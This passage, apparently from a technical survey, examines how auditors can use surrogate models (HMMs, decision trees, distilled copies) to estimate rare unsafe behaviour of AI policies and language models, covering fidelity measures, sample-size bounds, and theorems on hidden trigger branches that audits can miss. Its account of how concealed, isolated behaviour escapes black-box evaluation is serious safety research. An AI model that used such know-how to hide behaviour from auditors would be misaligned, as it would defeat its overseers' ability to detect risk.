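Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compare fidelity measures in the most detail, in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They studied when an open language model, whose internals anyone can inspect, can be used to explain a closed one that a company offers only as a service. They compared all 55 pairs of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true/false questions about short passages.

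For each question, they computed a model's log-odds, log p("true") − log p("false"). A value of 3 means that the model gives "true" about 95% of the probability it divides between the two answers. They then used four kinds of measure:

- **Prediction fidelity** compares the two models' log-odds across all questions.
- **Attribution fidelity** compares how the log-odds change when one sentence of the prompt is missing. This took 27,516 deletions per model.
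- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares what happens inside the models, such as how much attention each gives to a sentence, how far a deletion moves the final internal representation, and how closely that movement lines up with the direction that separates "true" from "false".
- **Cross-level fidelity** tests how well the surrogate's internal signals predict the other model's attributions.

Suppose two models both answer "true" with log-odds of 3. If deleting the first sentence lowers one model's log-odds to 0 and leaves the other's at 3, then only the first model depended on that sentence, even though their original predictions matched.

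Each score is an r², the share of variation in one model's numbers explained by a linear function of the other model's numbers. The table gives the median over pairs. The mechanistic rows cover only the five models whose internals were available.

| Measure | What it compares | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Log-odds | 0.718 |
| Attribution | Change in log-odds after a deletion | 0.451 |
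| Mechanistic | Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Mechanistic | Size of the internal movement | 0.843 |
| Mechanistic | Direction of the internal movement | 0.201 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's attention against the other model's attributions | 0.002 |
| Cross-level | Surrogate's direction of movement against the other model's attributions | 0.257 |

Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in all 55 model pairs. For Qwen 2.5-7B and Qwen 2.5-14B, attribution fidelity was 0.561 and prediction fidelity was 0.795. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Random variation between runs doesn't explain the gap, since even the noisiest pair could have scored about 0.91 despite that variation.

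Attention was the most misleading signal. The models attended to much the same sentences, but this was almost no help in telling whether a sentence pushed the answer toward "true" or "false".

Two models with a high prediction score can also respond differently to a change in instructions. On 400 questions from a harder reasoning test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction score of 0.84 when both received the same new system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a question). But the changes that the new prompts caused in their log-odds had an r² of at most 0.095, and of zero in one condition. An auditor who asks how a risk changes with the context needs these changes to match.

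Much of the overall prediction score reflected agreement on which answer to give. For the pair Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, Chlenski and colleagues found a score of 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 on questions whose right answer was "true" and 0.35 on those whose right answer was "false". On questions that shared a right answer and that both models answered correctly, the median prediction score over all pairs was only about 0.2, while attribution fidelity was 0.51 to 0.56. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because a surrogate could separate risky contexts from safe ones and still estimate poorly how risky each one is. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) also warns that a copy's uncertainty can diverge from the original's, because copying adds its own distortions.

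An r² also ignores scale. Suppose a surrogate's log-odds for an unsafe action are always double the original's. The r² is 1, but where the original's probability is one in a thousand, the surrogate's is about one in a million. Auditors should therefore compare the probabilities directly as well as calculating r².

Missing data are a further problem with closed models. The services returned only the 19 most probable tokens, so very unlikely answers had no recorded probability. Chlenski and colleagues left these cases out, which removed about a quarter of the deletions for a typical pair that included GPT-4.1. These were the cases where the closed model was most confident. A rare unsafe token would often be missing for the same reason, and the comparison would then omit the event being audited.

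Some questions were much easier to match than the average suggests. Chlenski and colleagues ranked questions by how heavily Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the sentence that mattered most to Qwen's answer also mattered most to GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question gave a 63% match on that same third. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions where the match was good. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the match fell to between 40% and 49%, even among the questions that looked most promising, so a surrogate that doesn't share the original's errors can't be relied on to explain them.

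All of these surrogates were neural networks, and nobody had trained them to imitate the models they stood in for. An auditor therefore can't infer from the figures how an HMM or a decision tree would score, but can still use most of the measures. To find an HMM's attribution fidelity, the auditor deletes a sentence from the prompt, computes the exact change in the HMM's probability of an unsafe continuation, and compares it with the change in the original's rate, estimated by sampling. An HMM whose predictions hardly change when "employee" replaces "coach" would probably score badly. The mechanistic measures are harder to apply to a tree, because it has no internal representation to compare with a network's.

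### From a distance to an error in the answer

Total variation distance, unlike r², limits how wrong a query can be. Suppose the original's joint distribution over contexts and outputs, P, and the surrogate's, Q, are a distance e apart. The auditor asks for the probability of an unsafe event A in context c, and the surrogate answers q = Q(A | c). Define two differences:

d₁ = P(A and c) − Q(A and c)

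d₂ = P(not A and c) − Q(not A and c)

Each is the difference between the probabilities that the models give to one event, so neither can exceed e in size. Substituting Q(A and c) = q · Q(c) and rearranging gives

P(A | c) − q = [(1 − q) · d₁ − q · d₂] / P(c)

The weights 1 − q and q add up to 1, so the expression in brackets can't exceed e in size either. Therefore

|P(A | c) − Q(A | c)| ≤ e / p(c)

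The same argument works with the two models swapped, so p(c) can be the context's probability under either model. The auditor can use the surrogate's probability, which can be computed exactly.

With e = 0.01 and a context of probability 0.2, the error is at most 0.05. If the surrogate's answer is 2%, the true value is between 0% and 7%. For a context of probability 0.001, the bound is 10, which is useless because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A tighter proof wouldn't fix this, because the original could act unsafely every time in that context and the surrogate never, and this difference alone would put them only 0.001 apart.

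If two policies always choose a single action and face the same distribution of contexts, e is the share of contexts on which they disagree. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees matched 97.9% of actions, so they could still differ from the original policy every time in a situation that makes up less than 2.1% of the states. For models that choose at random, *Total Variation Distance Meets Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes the distance as the smallest probability that the two outputs differ, over all ways of coordinating the models' random choices.

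### Why KL divergence per token guarantees so little

Developers usually report a copied language model's fit as loss or perplexity per token. An average divergence from the original of 0.5 nats (natural-log units) per token makes the copy's perplexity on the original's texts about 65% higher than the original's own. The divergence adds up over a whole text, reaching 16 nats after 32 tokens.

The usual way to turn a KL divergence into a total variation distance is Pinsker's inequality, which Leland and Choi use in their proofs:

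TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

For 16 nats it gives 2.8, although no total variation distance can exceed 1. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that the inequality says nothing once the divergence reaches 2, and lists the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality as a sharper alternative:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. For a divergence of 16 nats, this bound is 0.99999994. It is still about 0.98 for the previous section's copy with 10% higher perplexity, which has a divergence of about 3 nats. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 only if the divergence for the whole text is at most 0.0002 nats, or about six millionths of a nat per token.

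The consequences are just as bad for a single event. The KL divergence limits the error on that event only because grouping all texts into "unsafe" and "safe" can't increase the divergence. If the original always produced an unsafe text and the copy gave that a probability of one in a million, the grouped divergence would be ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8 nats. This is below 16 nats, so the reported fit doesn't rule it out. Even for one token and a divergence of 0.5 nats, an event to which the copy assigns a probability of one in a million could have a probability of about 5% under the original.

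The copy could still be right about how often the event occurs, because two models can write quite different texts and produce a certain phrase equally often. A per-token loss can't show whether they do.

### How many samples a check needs

An auditor who wants to estimate an agreement rate can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true rate is. To be within 0.01 of the truth with 95% confidence, the number of independent test cases must be at least

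n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

Halving the permitted error takes four times as many cases. When disagreements are rare, a different calculation gives a tighter limit. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After 18,400 cases with no disagreement, the limit is 0.00016, far below 0.01. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows more generally that an inequality based on KL divergence is never weaker than Hoeffding's and is much tighter when the observed rate is close to zero.

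This result also bounds the error in a query's answer. If two policies each choose a single action and their disagreement rate is at most 0.00016, the error is at most 0.16 in a context with probability 0.001. To limit the error to 0.01 in the same context, the auditor needs a disagreement rate below one in 100,000, which takes about 300,000 cases with no disagreements to establish.

For language models, the auditor can estimate the distance between whole texts without using KL divergence. Pote and Meel (2021), in *Testing Probabilistic Circuits*, build on the identity

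TV = average, over texts x drawn from P, of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

The auditor draws texts from the original model and computes each text's probability under both models. For the original, this is the product of the next-token probabilities. For an HMM, the forward algorithm computes it. Each text's contribution to the estimate lies between 0 and 1, so 18,400 texts are again enough to estimate the distance to within 0.01. This doesn't contradict the hardness results for HMMs in the previous section, because those results concern methods that must reach any desired precision.

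For many copies of language models, the distance would probably be too large to help the auditor. The KL divergence is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over the original's texts. If that average is 16 and most texts have a log-ratio near it, nearly every term in the estimate of the distance is close to 1, and so is the distance. The auditor would then have to compare the models on the unsafe event alone.

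Pote and Meel use the identity to formally test whether two circuits are close. The user chooses a distance that counts as close and a larger one that counts as far. The test accepts close pairs and rejects far ones with a chosen confidence, and may accept or reject pairs in between. It needs about 3,500 samples for limits of 0.01 and 0.11 at 95% confidence. It decided all 475 of their benchmark cases correctly, each within an hour.

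Bhattacharyya, Cormode and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction*, proved a stronger result for smooth, decomposable circuits that follow the same variable tree. Their algorithm estimates the distance to within a chosen percentage in polynomial time, even when the distance is extremely small, and they verified the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. Computing the distance exactly is #P-complete even if all the variables are independent. The algorithm processes partial assignments in groups and keeps a small weighted sample of each group, chosen to stay accurate for any values of the remaining variables.

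This algorithm works only when both models are circuits, so it can't compare an HMM with a neural original. An auditor could use it to compare two HMMs copied from the same original with different random seeds or numbers of hidden states. If the two are far apart, at least one is a poor copy, but even if they are close, they may share the same mistake.

### Checking the query itself

The most direct check is to run the original many times in context c and compare the share of unsafe outputs with the surrogate's answer. If the surrogate's answer is 2%, the original should act unsafely in about 10 of 500 runs, and 30 unsafe runs would show that the surrogate is wrong. About 18,400 runs are enough to estimate the true rate to within 0.01.

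All of these runs take place in the context that matters, so its rarity no longer weakens the result. For a context of probability 0.001, a total variation distance of 0.01 gives no guarantee, but 18,400 runs in that context give the same precision as in any other. This works only if the auditor can set up the context, such as a prompt or a simulated traffic situation. If the condition concerns something that happens later, such as "given that the reply ends with an apology", the auditor has to run the original and discard every run that doesn't meet it, which leaves about one run in a thousand if the condition has probability 0.001.

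Rare events still take many runs to check. If the rate of unsafe outputs computed from the surrogate is one in a million, it takes about 3 million runs without an unsafe output to confirm that the true rate is no higher than roughly that. Importance sampling can sometimes reduce the number of runs.

The surrogate is useful because it can answer thousands of queries after the auditor has checked only some of them by sampling the original. The auditor should draw those queries at random from the full list, and only after training the surrogate, so that nobody can tune it to them. If 300 such queries all pass, then with 95% confidence no more than about 1% of the queries on the list would fail.

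Running many checks also produces false alarms. At 95% confidence, up to 15 of 300 checks could fail by chance even if the surrogate were perfect. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor needs about 47,000 runs per query for a precision of 0.01, or 14 million in total. A precision of 0.05 reduces the total to about 560,000 but is useful only for risks of several percent or more.

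## Behaviour that an audit of the copy misses

An auditor can compare a surrogate with its original only in contexts that someone thought to test. In other contexts the two can behave quite differently, and the auditor can't detect this from the surrogate's exact answers. In experiments, simplified copies of transformers match their originals on familiar inputs but less well on new ones. A theorem about policies with hidden branches shows how many queries an auditor may need to find behaviour that occurs in only one situation among many.

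### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

Researchers often study a simplified version of a transformer to understand the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such versions still behave like the original on new kinds of input. They were checking an interpretability method, not auditing a policy.

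In a transformer, each position in a text has a query and a key, both of which are lists of numbers. The better an earlier position's key matches the current position's query, the more the earlier position influences the current one. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in several ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, which they found with a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
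- They sorted the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
- They gave all of a position's attention to the single best-matching key instead of spreading it over several. This is called one-hot attention.

The rest of the network stayed the same, so these copies kept far more of the original than a tree or an HMM does.

Some of the transformers had learned bracket languages, in which every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type. Friedman and colleagues measured how often the original and the simplified version made the same prediction on new texts similar to the training texts, on arrangements of brackets that weren't in the training texts, and on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Other transformers had learned to complete Java code, and their tests included deeper nesting and other programming languages.

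The simplified versions generally matched their originals better on familiar inputs than on new kinds. Sometimes the original handled the new inputs correctly and the simplified version didn't, and sometimes the reverse happened. For example, the simplified bracket model, which used one-hot attention, did better than the original on unseen nesting depths, so an auditor who tested the simplified version would have overestimated the original.

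Deeper nesting in Java, however, produced no gap, and neither did a toy task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, where the training data show "jump" only by itself. Since deeper nesting did produce a gap with brackets, an auditor can't tell from a description of the new inputs whether a copy will still match the original.

A simplification can be nearly perfect on familiar inputs and useless on others. For example, suppose each key has two numbers, and in the training texts the first ranges evenly from −5 to 5 and the second from −0.1 to 0.1. A simplified model that drops the second number still keeps 99.96% of the variation. But if a new kind of text moves the second number to 5, the model ignores what may now be the most important part of the key.

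*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in two tools that break a network's internal activity into readable features. Lim and colleagues fitted the tools to familiar text, then applied them to newer web pages, financial filings and prompts that tend to make language models state falsehoods. The change of text rotated the directions that the network used most, but the tools kept the old ones. The paper proves that, under a mild condition, any such mismatch worsens the tool's reconstruction of the activity by at least an amount proportional to the square of the mismatch.

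Partly repairing a tool takes a few seconds and about 2,000 samples of the network's activity on the new texts. For GPT-2 small on the falsehood prompts, replacing part of the network's activity with one tool's reconstruction changed the log loss by 0.0473 before the repair and by 0.0014 after it. For a larger model, Pythia-1.4B, the change fell only from 0.0354 to 0.0276. The repair needs examples of the new texts, so it can't prepare a copy for a kind of input that nobody has thought of.

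Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for a circuit, the small part of a network that carries out a particular task. (These circuits are unrelated to probabilistic circuits.) They kept the most important 5% of the connections and measured how much of the network's preference for the right answer survived. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full network.

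Rai and colleagues tested whether the part of a model they found using one variant of a task also worked on another variant. One task lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the part they found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. They compared 136 pairs of variants like these. Both parts worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

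A broader set of examples helped. A part of Llama-3.1-8B found from an equal mixture of arithmetic and box questions scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, while the part found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. An auditor should therefore train a surrogate on as wide a range of contexts as possible, although this covers only the kinds of context included.

A copy can also match the original on every familiar input while computing the outputs differently. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note on preliminary results, trained a replacement for a network layer that computes absolute values. A single repeated input made up 5% of the training data. The replacement learned a feature that recognised this input and produced the right output for it, although the original layer had no such feature. Because the mechanisms differ, their outputs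 may differ on new inputs.

Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the replacement to match how the original's output responds to small changes in the input. An auditor with access to the original could do this for some surrogates, but not directly for a decision tree, whose output doesn't change until an input crosses a threshold.

### A policy with one hidden branch

The failures so far resulted from how the copy was made. In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) describe a problem that no method of choosing queries can avoid.

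In their example, an episode starts in one state and then enters one of M branches, each with probability 1/M. On every branch the policy can take action 0 or action 1, and both earn the same reward. There are M possible policies, and policy i takes action 1 on branch i and action 0 on every other branch. All of them earn the maximum reward, so no one can tell from the reward which one a developer has deployed.

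The auditor may pick any state and learn exactly what the policy does there. Suppose each of the M policies is equally likely, and the auditor makes n queries, with n less than M, before naming one. The probability of naming the right one is at most (n + 1)/M. The proof has four steps:

1. As long as every answer is "action 0", the auditor learns only which branches to rule out. A fixed strategy therefore determines in advance which branches the auditor will try until the first "action 1", and there are at most n of them.
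2. The unusual branch is among these n with probability at most n/M. In that case, the auditor finds it.
3. Otherwise, M − n branches remain and all are equally likely, so a guess is right with probability 1/(M − n). This case has probability (M − n)/M, so it adds (M − n)/M × 1/(M − n) = 1/M.
4. The total is n/M + 1/M = (n + 1)/M. Choosing queries at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones and can't do better than the best of them.

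With 1,000 branches, a 90% chance of success requires n + 1 ≥ 900, or at least 899 queries. If a single query could expose up to b of the policies instead of one, the chance of success would be at most (nb + 1)/M by the same argument.

A program can make 899 queries in moments, but the bound becomes a serious obstacle when the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of features. If 40 yes/no features determine the branch, there are about 1.1 trillion branches. A 90% chance of success then takes about 990 billion queries, although 40 bits are enough to specify the unusual branch.

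The theorem concerns identifying the policy, which is more than some audits require. Every policy in the example takes action 1 in exactly one of every M episodes on average, so an auditor who knows the list of policies already knows the overall rate, but can't tell on which branches the action occurs. If action 1 were safe on most branches and dangerous on a few, the policy's safety would depend on which branches those were.

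### When the auditor sees only sampled actions

Most auditors see a single sampled action from each query instead of exact probabilities. Shihab and colleagues therefore consider M candidate situations, or triggers. Under a normal policy, actions at every trigger follow a distribution p₀. Under an anomalous policy, actions at one unknown trigger follow p₁ instead. The KL divergence from p₀ to p₁, written β, measures how much one sample helps to distinguish the two distributions.

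Any test that tells the two kinds of policy apart, with its false-positive and false-negative rates adding up to at most 1/3, needs on the order of M/β samples. Suppose the auditor runs the test on a normal policy and takes n samples in all. On average over the M possible positions of the anomaly, only n/M of these samples come from the trigger that matters, so the divergence between what the auditor would see in the two cases is at most nβ/M. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most √(nβ/2M). The two error rates must add up to at least 1 minus this distance, so the distance must be at least 2/3, which gives

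n ≥ 8M / (9β)

Shihab and colleagues worked out what this means in several settings. For two, they trained policies, measured how random the policies' actions were, and assumed an artificial change at one trigger. The table gives M/β, or its approximate order in the first row, and the resources needed for a practical scan that also guards against false positives from testing so many triggers.

| Setting | Candidate triggers | Change at the trigger | Minimum, to order of magnitude | Practical scan |
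|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible actions | 1,024 | One action rises from 50% to 52% | 2,560,000 | 88,722,840 |
| Simulated ant in a maze | 160 | Small shift in movement | 8,000 | 203,007 |
| Simulated ant in a maze | 160 | Shift five times as large | 320 | 8,121 |
| Breakout, a video game | 10,000 | Main action replaced by a worse one | 2,773 | 127,688 |

The Breakout minimum of 2,773 samples is too low. With that many, an auditor can visit at most 28% of the 10,000 screens, and no test can detect a change on a screen the auditor never visits. To keep the two error rates within 1/3, the auditor must have at least a two-thirds chance of visiting the changed screen, which takes about 6,700 samples. The formula is therefore most useful for small changes, where the auditor must sample every trigger many times.

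These settings show how the required effort grows, but they aren't evidence that trained policies contain such triggers, because Shihab and colleagues inserted the anomalies themselves.

### The same samples give the same surrogate

A surrogate doesn't help with this problem if the auditor trains it on the same kind of samples. The fitted surrogate depends only on the training samples, the settings and the random seed. If two original policies produce the same samples, fitting with the same settings and seed gives the same surrogate for both, so exact queries on it can't be used to tell the two policies apart.

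Suppose original policy A never acts unsafely in context c and original policy B always does, but the samples used to train the surrogate are the same for both because none includes c. Let q be the surrogate's probability of an unsafe action in c. Its error is q if the original is A and 1 − q if the original is B. These errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. A larger circuit or a better training program can't change this, because the samples don't distinguish A from B.

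Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a more general bound. Suppose a policy behaves differently only in trigger contexts, which make up a share ε of the test contexts and a larger share δ of the contexts in use. Let L be the difference in expected harm between trigger contexts and other contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m independent tests, any method of estimating the risk in use has a worst-case expected error of at least

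(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)ᵐ

The last factor is the probability that no test includes a trigger. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developers have rarely tested in snow. If one test in 10,000 includes snow, the probability that none of 1,000 tests includes it is 0.90. For an owner who drives only in snow, δ is 1, and if L is also 1, the error is at least 0.23. The bound also applies to an exact answer from a surrogate trained on those 1,000 tests, because that answer is another estimate based on the same data.

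The arithmetic is similar for rare behaviour in text. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10 million independent samples, a training set of 10 million samples has none of it with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

| Rate of the behaviour | Expected examples in 10 million samples | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 0.00005 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 0.37 |
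| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Some of the HMMs in earlier sections had training sets of this size. Ctrl-G's largest training set had 5 million samples, which gives a 61% chance of containing no examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 10 million samples. The auditor needs about 30 million samples for a 95% chance of including at least one example.

A behaviour that appears only once in 10 million texts can still be a substantial risk in a particular context. If one text in 10,000 contains a certain kind of request, and the original answers one such request in 1,000 harmfully, the combination appears once in 10 million texts, but anyone who makes that kind of request faces a risk of one in 1,000. Angell and colleagues also point out that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, the behaviour would come up about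 100 times.

The copy may miss a behaviour even if the training set contains one example of it, because rare texts have almost no effect on the fit. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports signs of this in neural copies of language models, some of which seem not to have learned low-probability outcomes well.

Training the copy on the original's full next-token probabilities, instead of only the tokens it chose, removes part of the problem. An unsafe token with a probability of one in 10 million is then visible even if the original never chooses it, provided the training set contains the context where it could appear. This doesn't help with contexts that are missing from the training set.

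### What makes hidden behaviour easier to find

The hidden-branch theorem is conditional, and Shihab and colleagues include a control to show that having many possible policies doesn't by itself make an audit hard. In the control, a policy must take a shortest path between opposite corners of an 8 × 8 grid. There are 3,432 such paths, all equally good. The auditor asks what the policy does in the starting square, follows that move to the next square, and repeats, learning the whole path after 14 queries.

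| Problem | Possible policies | Queries | Chance of identifying the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden branch | 1,024 | 921 | 90% |
| Corridor leading to hidden rooms | 128 | 115 | 90% |
| Shortest path on an 8 × 8 grid | 3,432 | 14 | 100% |

The first answer on the grid rules out half of the paths, while a typical answer on a hidden branch rules out one policy. The difficulty therefore depends on how much each query reveals, and it is not clear whether trained networks are more like the grid or the hidden branch. A network uses many of the same weights in every context, so unusual behaviour in one context may often show up in similar ones, which would help the auditor. However, a developer or attacker who wants to conceal a behaviour has a reason to make it as isolated as possible.

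Sampling can also do better than chance if the auditor has some idea of where to look and uses it, for example through importance sampling, described earlier. Angell and colleagues could also use their estimates for some requests to predict average and worst-case harm on untested requests.

A newer method needs only the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many texts at once and regularly shift effort toward the beginnings that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Suppose a harmful answer needs an unusual opening and then an unusual continuation, each with probability 1/1,000. Direct sampling finds about one such answer in a million texts. If the auditor generates 10,000 openings, keeps the ten or so unusual ones, and generates 10,000 continuations from those, about ten of the resulting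 texts will be harmful. Multiplying the two measured rates gives the probability.

These methods depend on some sign that a sample is getting closer to the event. The hidden-branch problem has no such sign, because every wrong branch looks the same. Parulekar and Liu note that text is also difficult because it changes in discrete steps, so they search among the model's internal activations instead. An auditor who finds rare examples can add them to the surrogate's training set. Each example then needs a weight that corrects for how much more often it appears there than in the original's output, or the surrogate will overstate the risk.

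Access to the network's weights breaks the argument about identical samples, because two originals that produced the same samples can still have different weights. A decision diagram derived from the weights, for example, would include the hidden branch. Srivastava also analyses a probe that reads a network's internal state and tries to detect whether a trigger is active. To estimate the risk in use to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

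m = 18 · ln(12/η) / (γ²r²)

samples, where γ is 1 for a perfect probe and close to 0 for a useless one. With γ = 0.8, r = 0.05 and η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 samples. The number doesn't depend on how rare the triggers were in testing, but the analysis allows the auditor to sample contexts from actual use, which is a large advantage in its own right. An auditor who could sample those contexts and also judge each outcome would need only about 740 samples for the same precision, by Hoeffding's inequality. A probe is therefore most useful when the harm is hard to observe.

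A trusted reference policy can help too, but the developer has to use it during training. Shihab and colleagues subtract a penalty from each policy's reward, equal to λ times the total variation distance between how the policy and the reference divide their time among states and actions. They assume that the reference earns the maximum reward V*. A policy with reward V and distance D then scores V − λD. If this is within α of the reference's score, then

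V − λD ≥ V* − α

and because V can't exceed V*, D is at most α/λ. On a 6 × 6 grid with α = 0.01, this reduced the number of acceptable paths from 252 to 16 with λ = 0.02, and to one with λ = 0.1.

Rare behaviour requires a much stronger penalty. To exclude a policy that differs from the reference a thousandth of the time, λ must exceed 1,000α. The reference must also be safe, and the developer must measure the distance D accurately, which runs into the same sampling problem when the difference is small. Shihab and colleagues describe the method as a mathematical remedy that has drawbacks in practice.

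### Dangers that only the copy has

A surrogate can also give a positive probability to unsafe behaviour that the original never shows. The usual training objective, the KL divergence from the original to the copy (often called forward KL), makes this likely. It penalises the copy heavily for giving too little probability to something the original does, but much less for giving some probability to things the original never does. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that a copy with limited capacity may therefore spread its probability too widely.

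*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) makes this precise for neural copies with the usual output step of a language model. Once training has settled, so that small changes to the copy no longer lower the loss, the copy's average entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) equals its average loss. The loss is the original's own entropy plus the divergence, so

entropy of the copy = entropy of the original + KL divergence, on average

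A copy with a divergence of 0.5 nats per token is therefore 0.5 nats per token more uncertain than its original. Divergence also equals added uncertainty for a decision tree in which each leaf stores the average of the original's action probabilities. Suppose a leaf covers wet and dry roads equally often, and the original swerves in 2% of cases on dry roads and never on wet ones. The leaf gives swerving a probability of 1% on both. If swerving is dangerous only on wet roads, the audit finds a danger that the original doesn't pose, even though the copy's overall rate of swerving is right.

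HMMs create false alarms by recombining pieces of safe texts. Suppose a language model that manages files writes "delete temporary files" half the time and "keep customer records" the other half. In an HMM with only one hidden state per position, the object can't depend on the verb. The best fit gives each verb and each object a probability of one half, so an exact query for "delete customer records" returns 0.25, even though the original model never writes this. A second hidden state at each position would let the HMM separate the two sentences, but real text has far more such combinations than any HMM has states.

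Smoothing, which keeps the HMM from giving any token a probability of zero, can also produce false alarms. If every hidden state gives a forbidden token a probability of at least one in a million, the probability that a 100-token text from the HMM contains it is at least about one in 10,000. An auditor who wants to rule out a risk of one in a million would then be measuring the effect of the smoothing, not the risk from the original model.

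A copy that is more uncertain than the original can still underestimate some dangers. Probabilities add up to 1, so if the copy gives too much to some outcomes, it must give too little to others. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the direction of the error on low-confidence outcomes changed with the size of the original model. An auditor therefore can't correct for the added uncertainty by dividing all the copy's answers by a constant.

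An auditor can expose a large false alarm with few runs of the original. If the surrogate gives "delete customer records" a probability of 0.25, eleven runs without that text are enough to reject the figure at 95% confidence. The smoothing example would take about 30,000 such runs. In both cases the auditor at least knows what to check, which is not true of a danger that is missing from the surrogate.

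Forward KL divergence is probably a better training objective than reverse KL for a surrogate used in an audit, even though it leads to more wasted checks. Reverse KL could reduce false alarms, because it penalises the surrogate for producing outputs that the original is unlikely to produce. But *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* notes that reverse KL also lets a surrogate concentrate on one common kind of output and ignore others. An ignored kind could be the unsafe one.

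## Bounds computed on the original network

An auditor can also build a simplified model directly from the network's weights, without training a copy. The model must include everything the network can do, and it may include more. Its highest possible risk is therefore a provable upper limit on the original network's risk, called a sound bound. The model can be much coarser than the decision diagrams compiled from small binary networks, because it doesn't have to match the network on every input.

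### Grouping states by yes/no conditions

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) builds such models for networks that choose a single action in each state and whose actions have partly random results. A predicate is a yes/no condition on the state, such as "at least two packages are on the truck". States that satisfy exactly the same predicates form one group.

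The auditor supplies the network, a description of the environment, the possible start states, the unsafe states and a limit on the risk. The program then works in a loop:

1. It begins with one predicate, which separates the unsafe states from the rest.
2. For each group and action, a solver searches for a state in the group where the network chooses that action, and works out which groups the results can fall in. If such a state exists, the model treats the action as possible anywhere in the group.
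3. The program computes the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, taking the worst available option at every step. If this is within the limit, the network's risk is too, and the program stops.
4. Otherwise, the program has a counterexample, and it checks whether the network can really behave that way. If so, the network exceeds the limit. If the program can't confirm this, it adds predicates and returns to step 2.

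Suppose a truck starts empty and has a 10% chance of dropping a package at each step, but only while it carries at least two. At first, all states without a dropped package are in one group. Some of them have two packages on the truck, so the model includes a 10% chance of a drop at every step, and the computed risk is 1. The program then splits this group in two by adding the predicate "at least two packages are on the truck". If the solver proves that the network never loads a second package, the truck can't leave the group with fewer than two, and the computed risk is 0.

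A counterexample is spurious if the network can't produce it. The environment may rule out one of its paths, or the network may take a different action somewhere along the path. A counterexample can also be spurious when each path is possible, because the risk usually comes from many paths together. Suppose the limit is 0.15 and the counterexample consists of two paths with probability 0.1 each. If one path is possible only from a start in the north and the other only from a start in the south, they give each start a risk of 0.1, which is under the limit. The program then adds predicates that separate the two starts.

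Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with a correct answer, because there are finitely many states and each round separates at least two that were in the same group. The program also finds a lower and an upper bound on the risk by moving the limit up and down.

The experiments covered 32 combinations of task and network. In one task, the network stacks blocks that sometimes fall, and a state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table. The other tasks are a sliding-tile puzzle and a delivery-truck problem. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and each run had a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Half of the runs finished, taking between 18 seconds and 10.6 hours. The table gives some of the results.

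| Task | Neurons per hidden layer | Lower and upper bound on the risk | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 16 | 0.37 to 0.41 | 18 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 32 | 0.25 to 0.27 | 33 seconds |
| 4 blocks | 64 | 0.17 to 0.19 | 2.1 hours |
| 6 blocks | 32 | 0.27 to 0.30 | 4 hours |
| 8 blocks | 32 | 0.95 to 1 | 8.7 hours |
| Tile puzzle | 32 | 0.10 to 1 | Unfinished |
| Delivery truck | 16 | 0.10 to 1 | Unfinished |

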